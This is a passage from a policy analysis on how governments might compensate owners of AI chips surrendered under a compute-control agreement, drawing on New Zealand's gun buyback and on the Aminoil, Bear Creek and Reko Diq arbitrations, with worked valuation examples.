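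Nobody knows what share of the banned guns New Zealand collected. If there were 240,000, owners surrendered or modified little more than a quarter of them. The lowest estimate, 55,000, must be wrong because owners surrendered or modified more guns than that. The police later decided that further research would not produce a reliable total, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Progress in addressing audit findings from the 2020 firearms buy-back and amnesty*.

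The police did have records of about 15,000 military-style semi-automatics, because owners had needed special permission for them. By February 2020 they had collected or accounted for 95% of these. They had also contacted every owner, and the owners knew that the police had a record of their guns. People without a valid licence could hand in guns without prosecution but received no money, and about 9% of the guns came in under this amnesty. Records and fear of prosecution therefore seem to have mattered as well as price. If the same is true of chips, generous prices will matter most for small clusters that do not appear in any sales record.

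### A price list for AI chips

A price list for chips could start with the used prices that Cao and colleagues recorded in March 2026. The percentages in the sketch below are illustrative.

| Entry | How to check it | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Model and memory | Serial number | H100: $18,500; A100 with 80 gigabytes: $5,800; A100 with 40 gigabytes: $1,900; V100: $60 |
| Age | Date of manufacture | 105% of the base price if under two years old, otherwise 100% |
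| Working condition | Standard stress test | 100% if it passes, 70% if it runs with faults, 25% if it does not run |
| Network equipment | Model number and a working test | 70% of its own base price if it works, 25% if not |

The list should price each memory size separately because the larger A100 costs three times as much as the smaller one. The condition bands start at 100% of the base price, unlike New Zealand's, because the base price is already that of a used chip. A further deduction for normal use would count the same wear twice. The list should cover network equipment only if the owner can't use it with permitted hardware, following New Zealand's rule for gun parts. Owners should also receive at least as much for a complete server as for its parts.

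Suppose an owner surrenders 24 H100s that are three years old. Twenty-two pass the test, one runs with faults and one is dead, so the owner receives $18,500 × (22 + 0.7 + 0.25), or about $424,600, for the chips. If the network equipment works and has a base price of $40,000, it adds $28,000.

The owner would receive $4,625 for the dead H100 alone. Paying for it prevents anyone from repairing it, but at that price traders might buy broken chips elsewhere and hand them in. To prevent this, the scheme could require proof that the claimant owned the chip before the announcement. It would also need a panel to value chips that a company designed for its own data centres and never sold, since they have no market price.

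### What happens when the list gets old

A fixed price list suits guns because they hold their value for a long time. New Zealand's list still values a Winchester model from 1907 at NZ$2,000. The country's second buyback, in 2021, used values from just before 12 November 2019, according to the New Zealand Gazette, so the prices were almost 15 months old when payments began.

Chips change in value much faster than guns. One-year rental contracts for the H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. With the running costs, occupancy and expected fall in rents assumed earlier, an H100 with three years left had an income value of about $10,000 at the October rent and $19,100 at the March rent. The rent rose 38%, but the chip's value rose 90% because its running costs stayed the same. A list that fixed the October value for a year would have underpaid an owner who surrendered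 1,000 such chips in March by about $9.1 million.

A fixed list can also pay too much. If the H100 ages like the A100, its used price will have dropped from $18,500 in March 2026 to about $12,600 in December. An owner who could still get the March price would have good reason to keep renting out the chip and surrender it on the last day. Gun buybacks in New Zealand and Australia both saw a rush of surrenders near the end, even though guns earn most owners nothing.

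The government could discourage this by lowering the price each month on a schedule announced in advance. The fall from $18,500 to $12,600 is about 4% a month. A price list fixed for the draft treaty's 120 days would be about 18% too high by the end from ageing alone.

Changes in rent are harder to handle because nobody can schedule them in advance. The government could adjust the list every month using a rental index, and top up earlier payments if prices rose, as New Zealand did for some models. But once the government announced the scheme, the index would also reflect the scheme's own effect on the market. New Zealand avoided this problem by using prices from before the attack.

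## Kuwait's takeover of Aminoil: book value against lost profits

New Zealand could set its own prices for its residents' guns. An agreement on AI chips would also cover data centres owned by foreign companies, which may have a claim under international law regardless of the local price list. The international rules on compensation grew out of disputes over factories, farmland and oil fields. In 1977, for example, Kuwait took over the business of Aminoil, an American oil company, and offered book value. Aminoil demanded its lost profits for the next thirty years, and the arbitrators accepted neither figure.

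### Full compensation or appropriate compensation

In the 1920s, Poland took over a German-owned nitrate factory at Chorzów in breach of a treaty. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held in Factory at Chorzów (1928) that Poland owed full reparation. A state that takes property unlawfully must put the owner, as far as possible, in the position it would have been in without the taking. The state must return the property or pay an equivalent sum, and also cover any further loss.

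Ten years later, US Secretary of State Cordell Hull demanded "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation for farmland that Mexico had taken from Americans. Under the Hull formula, a government that takes property, even lawfully, must pay its full value without long delay and in money the owner can use abroad.

Many newly independent countries thought this would make it too expensive to regain control of their resources. In 1962 the United Nations General Assembly passed Resolution 1803, which requires "appropriate compensation" under both national and international law. According to *Aminoil Revisited* (Hunter and Sinclair, 2005), the Assembly went further in its 1974 Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, which tried to leave the amount to national law. Hunter had been one of Kuwait's lawyers.

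"Appropriate" compensation can mean full compensation or something less, and lawyers kept arguing about the term at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which hears disputes that arose from the Iranian revolution. In his separate opinion, Brower (1986) insisted that customary international law still required full compensation. In another opinion, posted online by the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (2020), a judge called the appropriate standard "ill-defined and essentially meaningless". A government that paid the $15,000 book value of the example H100 when used ones sold for $18,500 might find it easier to defend the payment as appropriate than as adequate.

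### What an unlawful taking adds

Bishop's *International Arbitration of Petroleum Disputes* (1998) surveys the published oil cases. Under these cases, a taking is unlawful if the government discriminates, has no public purpose, breaks a contractual promise not to take the property, or makes no provision for payment. In *Amoco International Finance Corp. v. Iran* (1987), the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal held that different rules of compensation apply to lawful and unlawful takings.

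In another case Bishop describes, the only difference between a lawful and an unlawful taking was that the unlawful one allowed two extra remedies. The owner may get the property back, or may get any increase in its value between the taking and the award. Suppose an H100 is worth $18,500 when its owner surrenders it, and a shortage has raised the price to $25,000 by the time a tribunal decides the case. The owner would receive $18,500 plus interest if the taking was lawful and could claim $25,000 if it was not. If the price had fallen to $8,000, the owner would still receive $18,500, so unlawfulness can raise the payment but not lower it.

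A chip agreement would probably be lawful if every owner were paid on the same terms. A government would take a bigger legal risk if it exempted its national companies, or if it had attracted a foreign data centre with a contractual promise not to take the hardware for ten years.

Hunter and Sinclair add that the Chorzów judgment suggests a government owes lost profits only when it takes property unlawfully. Aminoil therefore had a strong reason to argue that Kuwait's takeover was unlawful.

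### A small oil company in a boom

In 1948 the ruler of Kuwait gave the American Independent Oil Company, or Aminoil, the right to extract and sell oil from part of the border zone with Saudi Arabia for 60 years. When this concession expired in 2008, Aminoil was to hand over its wells and buildings without payment. Aminoil was a small producer, and its costs were high because its heavy, sulphurous oil needed expensive treatment. In 1973 Kuwait and Aminoil provisionally agreed to raise the company's tax rate from 57% to 80%. They also agreed that future negotiations should leave Aminoil a reasonable chance of earning "a reasonable rate of return" on its capital.

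The official price of oil then quadrupled. Even at the higher tax rate, Aminoil's yearly profit rose from about $4 million in 1973 to $40.6 million in 1976, according to the Arbitration Tribunal's *Kuwait v. The American Independent Oil Company (AMINOIL)* (1982). Kuwait considered this a windfall, since it came from the price of oil and not from anything the company had done. It wanted Aminoil to accept the "Abu Dhabi formula", a set of much heavier taxes that Gulf states had adopted in 1974. By 1977 Kuwait offered to let the company keep $7.5 million a year, while the company wanted $18 million to $20 million. The talks failed, and on 19 September Kuwait ended the concession and took everything Aminoil owned there.

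The concession barred Kuwait from cancelling it early. Two of the three arbitrators interpreted this promise as a ban on confiscation only, and reasoned that a takeover with fair compensation is not confiscation. In their view, a state could give up its right to nationalise only by saying so expressly and for a limited time. The third, Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, thought the promise covered any early termination and that the takeover was therefore unlawful. He still agreed with the final order, so the disagreement did not change the sum.

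### Why the tribunal rejected Kuwait's figure

Kuwait argued that the oil industry had developed its own custom of compensating companies at "net book value", which this report calls book value. In a series of nationalisations between 1971 and 1977, governments had paid only that amount, and the companies had accepted it. The tribunal disagreed, for reasons given in the extract from its award in YCA's *The Government of the State of Kuwait v. The American Independent Oil* (1984).

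In those settlements, companies often received service contracts, long-term supplies of oil or other benefits on top of book value, and many of these benefits remained secret. When Kuwait took over the far larger Kuwait Oil Company in 1975, for example, the settlement included a long-term supply agreement. If a company accepts $50 million for assets worth $200 million but also gets a supply contract worth $160 million, the cash alone is a poor measure of the assets' value. Aminoil lost its whole relationship with Kuwait and got no such contract.

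The tribunal also doubted that the settlements could create a legal rule. A practice becomes customary international law only if states follow it because they believe the law requires it. The oil companies had accepted low payments under heavy economic pressure, partly because they needed to keep supplying their customers. The settlements were valid, but they did not bind a company that had not agreed to one.

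Chip owners could face an argument like Kuwait's. A large AI company might surrender its chips at a low price in return for a licence to keep working at an approved site. The government might later cite that price to a small cloud company that was getting no licence.

The arbitrators also rejected book value because it ignores inflation. Suppose part of a refinery cost $10 million in 1958 and should last 40 years. By 1977 its book value would be $5.25 million. If construction costs had doubled, a new one would cost $20 million, and the depreciated replacement cost would be $10.5 million. The tribunal thought it unfair to base compensation on an old purchase price that had "no relation to the actual present cost". It also noted that a company that loses a concession has to reinvest elsewhere at current prices.

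### Why it rejected the company's figure

Aminoil suggested two ways to calculate its loss. The first was to add up all its expected profits until 2008, discount them to the present and claim nothing for the buildings, which Kuwait would have received free that year anyway. The second was to count about ten years of profits and add the value of the physical assets. The tribunal accepted both methods in principle despite their speculative forecasts, since every valuation method involves some speculation, but it objected to the inputs Aminoil had used.

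Aminoil had calculated its profits under the 1961 tax terms. But it had been paying the higher 1973 taxes for years, and in negotiations it had accepted that it owed Kuwait something under the Abu Dhabi formula. A buyer of the business in 1977 would not have expected the 1961 taxes to return.

The company's forecasts for the oil industry also conflicted with its conduct. Over the years it had repeatedly asked for a reasonable rate of return, and it had never counted on keeping the full benefit of an oil boom. The tribunal concluded that a reasonable return was the company's "legitimate expectation", meaning what it could fairly count on given the contract and the behaviour of both sides.

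The value of the lost profits depended heavily on these choices. If Aminoil had earned its 1976 profit of $40.6 million every year until June 2008, the total would have been about $1.25 billion before discounting. The company claimed $2.587 billion for the takeover. Much of the claim must therefore have come from profits larger than any it had yet made. Discounted at 10%, $40.6 million a year is worth about $385 million. At the same rate, $10 million a year, the profit the tribunal considered reasonable for 1975 to 1977, is worth about $95 million.

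AI companies might find it easier than Aminoil to show that they expected high profits, because few have agreed to limit their returns. That could change if governments first licensed AI data centres on terms that capped profits and later took the chips. A company that had operated for years under such a cap would struggle to claim compensation as if the cap did not exist.

### From $206 million to $179.75 million

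The tribunal valued the physical assets at their depreciated replacement cost, valued the business separately "as a source of profit", and added the two to reach about $206 million. Hunter and Sinclair point out that the tribunal explained its calculations only briefly and did not say how many years of profit it had included.

Adding the two values risks paying for the same thing twice. The example H100 has a depreciated replacement cost of $15,000 and three years of life left. Suppose a regulator lets the owner recover that $15,000 in equal parts over the three years, plus a 10% return each year on whatever has not yet been recovered. The owner receives $6,500, $6,000 and $5,500. Discounted at 10%, these payments are worth $15,000, the same as the chip. An owner paid $15,000 for the chip and another $15,000 for its reasonable profits would receive $30,000, the price of a new H100. A valuer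 can avoid paying twice by adding only profits above a normal return on the hardware, as the Supreme Court suggested for the laundry's customers.

A reasonable rate of return also excludes a windfall. The regulated owner would receive $4,300 less than the chip's income value at forecast market rents, which was $19,300.

The tribunal then deducted what Aminoil owed. Kuwait had claimed $140 million: $32 million under the 1973 terms, $90 million under the Abu Dhabi formula and $18 million for debts it had paid on the company's behalf. The tribunal let Aminoil keep $10 million a year from January 1975 until the takeover and treated any profit above that as Kuwait's. This excess profit came to about $51 million in 1975 and 1976 alone. The tribunal allowed Kuwait $123 million in total, which reduced the award to $83 million.

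The deduction could have been far larger. The 1948 concession linked certain payments to the official price of gold, and the 1973 agreement abolished that link. Aminoil argued that the 1973 agreement was invalid so that it could recover $423 million in royalties and taxes. Kuwait replied that, if so, the gold clause still applied and Aminoil owed it $1.868 billion. Aminoil disputed this. It lost the argument about 1973, but winning might have left it worse off.

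The tribunal awarded compound interest at 7.5% a year for the delay since 1977 and another 10% a year for inflation. Over about 4.8 years, the combined rate of 17.5% turned $83 million into roughly $179.75 million. At 7.5% alone, the total would have been about $117 million.

Hunter and Sinclair agree with critics of the inflation allowance, who argued that a valuer should account for inflation when calculating the replacement cost and that interest should only compensate for delay. But American consumer prices were rising by about 10% a year, so 7.5% interest alone would have left the company with less purchasing power than it was owed in 1977. A market interest rate would usually have covered both delay and expected inflation without a separate allowance.

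| | Aminoil's case | Kuwait's case | Tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Lost profits | Net book value | Depreciated replacement cost plus a reasonable return |
| Compensation for the takeover | $2,587 million | Book value of the assets | $206 million |
| Refund of royalties and taxes | $423 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Deduction for Kuwait's claims | Disputed | $140 million, plus damages for poor oilfield practice | $123 million |
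| Balance before interest | Up to $3,010 million | Book value minus at least $140 million | $83 million |
| Balance with interest and inflation | | | About $179.75 million |

Aminoil might have ended up owing money under Kuwait's approach. A month before the takeover, the company had valued its Kuwaiti assets at $44.6 million after liabilities. If their book value was close to that figure, Kuwait's claims would have exceeded it by about $95 million.

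Kuwait paid the award within a couple of weeks. The tobacco company R. J. Reynolds had bought Aminoil for $40 million in 1970, and it sold the company for $1.7 billion two years after the award. Hunter and Sinclair think neither side could have felt aggrieved, since Kuwait had acquired assets worth many times what it paid.

### When is book value fair?

Governments like book value because they can calculate it without forecasting the price of oil or computing. It also excludes any later rise in price. In mid-2024, when some H100s sold for $50,000, an owner who had bought one for $30,000 six months earlier and chosen to depreciate it over six years would have had a book value of $27,500. A government paying book value would have paid $22,500 less than the market price.

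But book value excludes boom prices only for owners who bought before the boom. If a company paid the $50,000 for a chip and also depreciated it over six years, the chip's book value in December 2026 would be about $29,200, compared with $15,000 for the owner who paid $30,000 in December 2023. The government would reimburse the first company for part of the scarcity premium it had paid, even though the two chips do the same work.

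Accounts also serve purposes other than compensation. American tax law currently lets companies deduct the full cost of most new equipment in its first year, so a chip can have a tax value of zero while the accounts for investors still show most of its cost. The Aminoil tribunal allowed accounting or tax values only if the owner had arrived at them reasonably. Even a reasonable value may leave out something a buyer would pay for, such as a profitable contract.

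The tribunal did consider book value suitable for a recent investment whose original cost is close to its current replacement cost. Many AI chips fit that description better than Aminoil's old refinery did.

The example H100's book value equals its depreciated replacement cost, $15,000, only while a new one still costs $30,000. If a shortage raises that price to $36,000, the depreciated replacement cost is $18,000, and an owner paid book value gets $3,000 too little. If the price falls to $20,000 after a better chip comes out, the depreciated replacement cost is $10,000, and an owner paid book value gets $5,000 too much. In that second case, Aminoil's objection to historical cost would help the government.

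The tribunal also wanted a measure that would not "make nonsense of foreign investment", particularly since Kuwait welcomed foreign investors and itself invested heavily abroad. A government that wants companies to keep building lawful computing services has the same reason to pay more than an outdated book value. That reason is weaker for clusters built for training runs the agreement forbids, because the government wants no more of them.

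### Two owners of identical chips

Suppose two companies each bought 10,000 H100s for $30,000 apiece in December 2023. One depreciates them over four years and the other over six. When both surrender their chips in December 2026, the first company's book value is $75 million and the second's is $150 million.

If the chips earned the same rent, the two companies have collected the same cash, but the first has reported $75 million more in depreciation and therefore lower profits. Under Kuwait's rule, the government would pay the second company twice as much because it assumed its chips would lose value more slowly. Both companies' accounts might meet the tribunal's requirement that accounting values be reasonable.

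The tribunal's approach to physical assets avoids this problem because it bases the deduction for age on actual wear and obsolescence, so chips in the same condition get the same deduction. If new H100s cost $30,000, each company receives $150 million with a six-year life or $120 million with a five-year life. The choice of lifespan still changes each company's compensation by $30 million, but it no longer depends on the company's own accounts.

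The first company might reply that it chose four years because it ran its chips much harder. The valuer should then test the chips. If they have only one year left out of four, $75 million is the right depreciated figure for that company. If they perform like the second company's chips and are likely to last as long, the first company should receive the full $150 million.

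## Two mines that were never built: paying for future profits

Aminoil had sold oil for years before Kuwait took it over, so the arbitrators could compare its forecasts with its past profits. A company still building its first AI data centre has no past profits. Investors in two unbuilt mines had the same problem when they filed claims against Peru and Pakistan at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body that administers arbitration between foreign investors and governments. Both relied on treaties that set compensation at market value. One got back roughly what it had spent, and the other won about 17 times its spending on exploration.

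### Santa Ana: $522 million claimed, $18 million awarded

Bear Creek, a Canadian company, planned a silver mine at Santa Ana in southern Peru, near the Bolivian border. Peru's constitution bars foreigners from owning mines so close to a border unless the government declares the project a public necessity, which it did in November 2007. Many local people opposed the mine, and in June 2011, after protests that spring, the government cancelled the declaration. The arbitrators in ICSID's *Bear Creek Mining Corporation v. Republic of Perú* (2017) held that this was an unlawful expropriation. They wrote that the government had supported the project until it "panicked" and had never raised its concerns with the company.

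Bear Creek asked for $522.2 million, according to Mining Weekly's *Week-long hearings over Bear Creek's Santa Ana arbitration claim get under way*. Part of this was for a second mine, Corani, which the company said it could no longer finance. For Santa Ana alone, the two sides proposed a wide range of figures to the arbitrators.

| Basis | Value of Santa Ana |
|---|---|
| Company's forecast of 24 years of profits, discounted at 10% | $224.2 million |
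| The same, with a different long-term silver price | $333.7 million |
| Average of seven stock market analysts | $257.8 million |
| Company's forecast with Peru's corrections | $70 million |
| Santa Ana's share of the company's stock market value | $89.1 million |
| Money spent since November 2007 | $18.2 million |

The arbitrators required the company to prove that a willing buyer would have paid a price based on forecast profits, and they were not persuaded. The project still lacked many permits, and no similar mine operated in the area. Even if the company had obtained every permit, the arbitrators saw little prospect that local people would let the mine open.

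The arbitrators therefore awarded the company its sunk cost. Bear Creek had spent $21,827,687 on Santa Ana, and they subtracted $3,590,095 for work done before the 2007 declaration, leaving $18,237,592. Bear Creek Mining (2017) announced that interest and legal costs brought the total to about $30.4 million. One arbitrator, Philippe Sands, would have awarded less because he thought the company had contributed to the unrest. The other two replied that officials had known about and approved its dealings with local communities.

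After rejecting the forecast, the arbitrators based their valuation on the money spent and did not discuss the share price. The day before Peru announced its decision, the stock market valued the whole company at $464 million. Peru's experts attributed 19.2% of that, or $89.1 million, to Santa Ana, using analysts' estimates of how the value divided between the two mines. The company objected that buyers of whole mining companies were then paying an average of 63.7% above the share price, which would raise the figure to about $146 million. Shareholders already knew about the protests, so either figure is probably closer to what a buyer would have paid than $18.2 million is.

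### Reko Diq: $4.1 billion for an unbuilt copper mine

Tethyan Copper, a joint venture of the mining companies Antofagasta and Barrick, had a 75% interest in Reko Diq, a huge copper and gold deposit in the Pakistani province of Balochistan. It spent over $240 million on exploration, completed a feasibility study in 2010 and applied for a mining lease in February 2011. The province refused the lease that November. The arbitrators in ICSID's *Tethyan Copper Company Pty Limited v. Islamic Republic of Pakistan* (2019) had to decide what Tethyan's share of the mine was worth on the day of the refusal.

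Tethyan's expert, Graham Davis, valued the mine at $8.49 billion. Two of Pakistan's experts thought it was worth nothing. A third, James Burrows, started from the price Antofagasta and Barrick had paid for Tethyan in 2006. He roughly doubled that price because metal prices had risen, reduced it because Pakistan had become a riskier place to invest, and added $75 million for exploration. His valuation came to at most $149.2 million.

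The arbitrators rejected Burrows' figure because since 2006 the known resources had nearly doubled and Tethyan had worked out how to mine them. Burrows also conceded at the hearing that Pakistan had instructed him to use the 2006 price, and that every major investment decision he had seen a mining company make relied on discounted cash flow. The arbitrators started from Davis's figure instead and reduced it by more than half.

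| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Davis's valuation | $8,490 million |
| Deduction for risks to the project, such as water, security and funding | −$1,843 million |
| Deduction for swings in metal and oil prices over the mine's 56 years | −$2,430 million |
| Deduction for possible increases in construction costs | −$130 million |
| Value of Tethyan's share | $4,087 million |
| Interest up to the award | $1,753 million |
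| Legal costs | $62 million |
| Total | About $5,900 million |

The last three amounts come from Debevoise & Plimpton (2019), Tethyan's law firm, which described the award as the second largest in ICSID's history.

### Discounting a mine for 56 years

Much of the difference between the experts came from how they discounted for risk. An ordinary cash flow forecast uses one rate to allow for both delay and risk. At 10%, $100 due in 30 years is worth $5.73 today. Davis objected that using a single rate treats income as riskier with every extra year, although a mine is not much riskier in its thirtieth year than in its tenth.

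Davis's "modern" method deducts for risk first, mainly by using the prices at which traders had already agreed to buy and sell metals in the future. It then discounts the reduced income at the interest rate on US government debt, at most about 3% in this case. If the deduction for risk is 30%, the $100 becomes $70, which is worth $28.84 today at 3%, five times the ordinary result. The method also simulates how managers would respond to changing prices, for instance by expanding the mine when copper is expensive. Brattle, the consultancy that worked with Davis, therefore calls it a real-options approach in *Valuation of copper-gold mining project*.

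Pakistan's experts replied that this was the ordinary method with inflated metal prices and too low a discount rate. The arbitrators accepted the method because a Canadian committee of mineral valuers had described it as one of two standard ways to discount a mine's income, so a real buyer might well have used it. As a check, they looked at an updated version of Tethyan's conventional forecast, which valued its share at $3.02 billion. Their award was about a third higher than that.

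The method does not always favour investors. Brattle had also used a version of it for Peru in the Bear Creek case, valuing Santa Ana at $32 million to $119 million, well below Bear Creek's conventional forecast. Stanimir Alexandrov, one of Peru's lawyers in that case, sat on the Tethyan tribunal. In 2017 Pakistan tried to disqualify him, partly because he was counsel in another case where the same unusual method was in dispute. The attempt failed, according to *Fear of the unknown*.

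The choice of method matters less for AI chips because they don't last as long as mines. For $100 due in three years, the ordinary method gives $75, and Davis's method with the same 30% deduction gives $64.

### When will a tribunal accept a forecast?

The World Bank's Guidelines on the Treatment of Foreign Direct Investment (1992), which are not binding, recommend discounted cash flow for a business with a proven record of profit. The business should have operated long enough to supply data for a forecast and been reasonably certain to keep earning. For a business that has proved unprofitable, they recommend liquidation value, which is what its assets would fetch in a closing-down sale. For other assets, they suggest replacement cost, or a recent book value if it is close to replacement cost. Neither mine had ever sold anything, so neither would have met the test for discounted cash flow.

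Some tribunals have since been more flexible. In *Vivendi v. Argentina* (2007), the arbitrators said that an investor without past profits could prove future profits by pointing to similar businesses that it or others had run successfully, although this investor had not proved its case. In *Crystallex v. Venezuela* (2016), the tribunal accepted that an unbuilt gold mine would have made money, because the company had measured the deposit, gold has a world price and mining costs are well known in the industry. It then valued the mine using share prices and comparable companies.

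In *Khan Resources v. Mongolia* (2015), by contrast, the arbitrators refused to use a forecast even though the uranium mine had proven reserves, because they did not know who would have financed the mine or whether the investor would still have been involved when it opened. Instead, they based the award on past offers to buy the mine and the company's shares.

The Tethyan arbitrators reviewed these cases and reduced the problem to two questions: whether the project would have opened and made a profit if the government had kept its promises, and, if so, whether a tribunal can estimate that profit with reasonable confidence. A "fundamental" uncertainty about the first rules out a profit forecast, while smaller uncertainties only lower the estimate. Reko Diq had no lease, no agreement with the government on commercial terms and no completed financing. But its owners had run large mines elsewhere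 and were ready to invest heavily, and Pakistani officials had themselves expected the mine to be very profitable. The arbitrators concluded that it would have opened.

This approach can turn a small difference in the odds into a large difference in compensation. Imagine a mine that has cost $20 million so far and will be worth $400 million if it opens. A buyer who sees a 45% chance of that would pay up to $180 million, and one who sees a 55% chance would pay up to $220 million. A tribunal that first asks whether the mine would probably have opened could award only the $20 million already spent in the first case, but $220 million in the second.

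The Bear Creek arbitrators could have avoided such a jump by reducing the forecast. Peru's experts had suggested deducting 27% or 80% for the risk that local opposition would stop the mine. Those deductions would have reduced the experts' own figure of $70 million to $51 million or $14 million.

### Should investors just get their money back?

Peru argued that anyone can check sunk costs, while a forecast depends on assumptions the claimant chooses. Its experts had cut the estimated value of Santa Ana by more than two thirds by changing a few of those assumptions. Peru also cited *Wena Hotels v. Egypt* (2000), in which the arbitrators awarded only the money invested even though a hotel had operated for a year and a half. IISD's *Bear Creek v. Peru* (2018) notes that the tribunal in *Copper Mesa v. Ecuador* took the same approach to a project that had not begun operating.

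An investor who is paid forecast profits also avoids most of the work of earning them. Davis expected Reko Diq to need $10.8 billion in capital spending and subtracted it in the forecast, but Tethyan never had to raise the money, build the mine or run it for half a century. The deductions for risk are supposed to account for this, so a fair award depends heavily on getting them right.

The Tethyan arbitrators gave the main argument against sunk cost. They reasoned that the company had raised the value of its investment by far more than it had spent, because it had found out what was in the ground and how to extract it. Exploration companies depend on such gains because most of them find nothing. If ten companies each spend $20 million and one finds a deposit worth $400 million, the group has doubled its $200 million. If the government then takes the deposit and pays the successful company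 $20 million, the group loses $180 million, and few investors would fund exploration on those terms.

The same applies to AI start-ups, most of which will probably never earn back what they spend on computing. If a scheme paid owners only their sunk costs, the few start-ups that succeeded would lose the gains that had justified the risk.

Reimbursing sunk costs can also overcompensate owners. The Bear Creek arbitrators doubted that Santa Ana would be profitable "in the foreseeable future, if at all", yet they awarded the company everything it had spent since 2007. A buyer would not pay $50 million for a hopeless project just because its owner had spent that much. A scheme that reimbursed all spending would also encourage owners to spend more once they expected a surrender, so it would need a cutoff date, like the one the FCC used for Huawei equipment.

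### What Tethyan's owners received

Tethyan's owners did not collect the $5.9 billion. In March 2022 they agreed in principle to settle with Pakistan and Balochistan, and the parties signed the final agreements that December. Mining Journal reports that Pakistani state-owned companies agreed to buy Antofagasta's position for $900 million. Antofagasta's proceeds came to $945 million, according to AJ Bell's *Antofagasta exits Reko Diq as Barrick Gold updates plans for project*. That is less than a third of its half of the award, and it also gave up its interest in the mine.

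Barrick chose a stake in the mine instead of the money. Barrick (2022) says it now owns half of the project, and that federal state-owned companies and Balochistan own a quarter each.

In December 2026 Barrick suspended all operations at Reko Diq after an attack killed eight employees and contractors, according to Dunya News' *Barrick Mining suspends operations at Reko Diq project following terrorist attack* (2026). The arbitrators had to estimate the probability of this kind of event when they deducted for security risks, although an attack 15 years after the valuation date isn't evidence of what a buyer would have paid in 2011.

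### The United Nations postpones the question

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has spent years on reforms to how investors and governments settle disputes. Its working group has a draft provision on how tribunals should assess damages, and draft guidelines on the calculations. UNCITRAL's *Remaining provisions on procedural and cross-cutting issues* (2026) records that in January 2026 the group chose eleven provisions on the conduct of proceedings to send to the full commission. The damages provision was not among them, and IISD's *UNCITRAL Working Group III Advances ISDS Reform but Progress Remains Slow* (2026) reports that the group deferred its discussion of damages.

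The commission adopted some of the reforms at a session that ended on 10 July, according to ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026). The Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment's *Time, form and coalitions*, whose authors have campaigned to reform damages, warns that the later date for that topic "may never materialise".

Governments negotiating a chip agreement therefore have no UN rule to copy. They could write their own, but foreign owners might still bring claims under older investment treaties unless the governments changed those too.

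### The value of being able to wait

A company can abandon a project that turns out badly. Suppose an AI product has a 10% chance of paying $1,000 million and needs another $200 million of computing capacity. The company will learn in a year whether the product has succeeded and, if it has, will receive the $1,000 million then. At a discount rate of 10%, the project's value depends on when the company must commit the $200 million.

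| When the company must commit | Calculation | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.1 × $1,000 million/1.1 − $200 million | −$109 million |
| After it knows the outcome | 0.1 × ($1,000 million − $200 million)/1.1 | $73 million |

Being able to wait is worth the difference, $182 million. About $164 million of it comes from the 90% chance that the company never spends the $200 million. The other $18 million comes from keeping the money for an extra year. A valuer who assumed the company would build regardless would conclude that the project was worthless.

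Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% doubles the option's value to $145 million, and the company may have little evidence for either percentage. A buyer would also ask whether the company has something to sell that its rivals can't get, such as a scarce power connection or an early place in the queue for new chips. If anyone with $200 million could enter the market after the good news, competition would reduce the $1,000 million.

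A recent offer for the site or the company would be the best evidence, because a market price may already include the value of waiting, as in the American pepper case. A valuer who has already counted the chance of success in the forecast should not add the option's value again. Davis's method, for instance, included the managers' freedom to adapt. An owner who surrenders chips but can still rent the same capacity at an approved site next year has kept most of the option.

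### Three AI companies with different claims

The most useful checklist for AI companies comes from *Rusoro v. Venezuela* (2016), another gold mining case. The arbitrators said that discounted cash flow works properly if a business meets all or a significant part of six conditions. The table applies these conditions to a cloud company that has rented out its chips on long leases, a laboratory that sells AI models but makes no steady profit, and a company that is still building its first cluster.

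| Condition | Cloud company | Laboratory | Unfinished cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial record | Yes | Revenue but no steady profit | None |
| Reliable forecast from before the dispute | Yes, from the leases | Plans exist but change quickly | Only a construction plan |
| Predictable prices | Until the leases end | No | Only with a signed customer |
| Secure funding | Yes, from rent | Depends on new investors | Only if lenders have committed |
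| Meaningful discount rate | Yes, from lenders | Hard to determine | Hard to determine without a customer |
| Predictable regulation | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The cloud company has the strongest claim to future income. If its leases bring in $50 million a year after costs for four years, they are worth about $158 million at a 10% discount rate. At the rates Nishball and colleagues reported for chip rentals, the value is $174 million using the 5.9% rate for safer rentals and $117 million using the 25.4% rate for riskier ones. Growth doesn't affect these figures because the leases fix the rent. The valuer still has to check whether customers could cancel, and should treat income after the fourth year as much less certain.

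The laboratory's value depends mostly on growth. Suppose its revenue is $1 billion a year, and it breaks even for five years while revenue grows, then earns a 20% profit on steady revenue for ten years.

| Yearly growth for five years | Value at 10% | Value at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $2.8 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 50% | $5.8 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 100% | $24.4 billion | $7.5 billion |

The highest figure is 28 times the lowest. If the laboratory loses $500 million a year for the first five years instead of breaking even, its value falls by $1.9 billion at a 10% discount rate or $1.3 billion at 25%, which makes the lowest figure negative. A tribunal could easily believe that the laboratory would have become profitable and still decide that it could not estimate the profit. It might then look at what investors had recently paid for the laboratory's shares, much as the Khan arbitrators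 relied on offers. It would also have to work out how much of the value the laboratory had lost, because the laboratory would still have its staff, its models and perhaps its customers after surrendering its chips.

The unfinished cluster resembles the two mines. Suppose its owner has spent $300 million and needs another $700 million to finish it. It would open in a year and then earn $300 million a year after costs for six years. Net of the remaining $700 million, the project is worth about $488 million at a 10% discount rate but only $8 million at 25%. At 10%, opening a year late would reduce the value to $380 million, and earning $250 million a year instead of $300 million would reduce it to $290 million.

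A signed customer and committed loans would support the lower rate, though they might not be enough. In *PSEG v. Turkey* (2007), contracts set the investor's future income, and the arbitrators still awarded only what it had spent. On the same basis, the cluster's owner would get $300 million. This would be far too little if the 10% forecast were right. If the 25% forecast were right, the project would be worth $8 million as a going venture, and the government would pay $292 million more than that. Even then, the project may be worth more than $8 million, because the owner could stop building and sell the chips that have already arrived.

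## Pricing an asset under assumed rules: Northern Rock and Nvidia's H20

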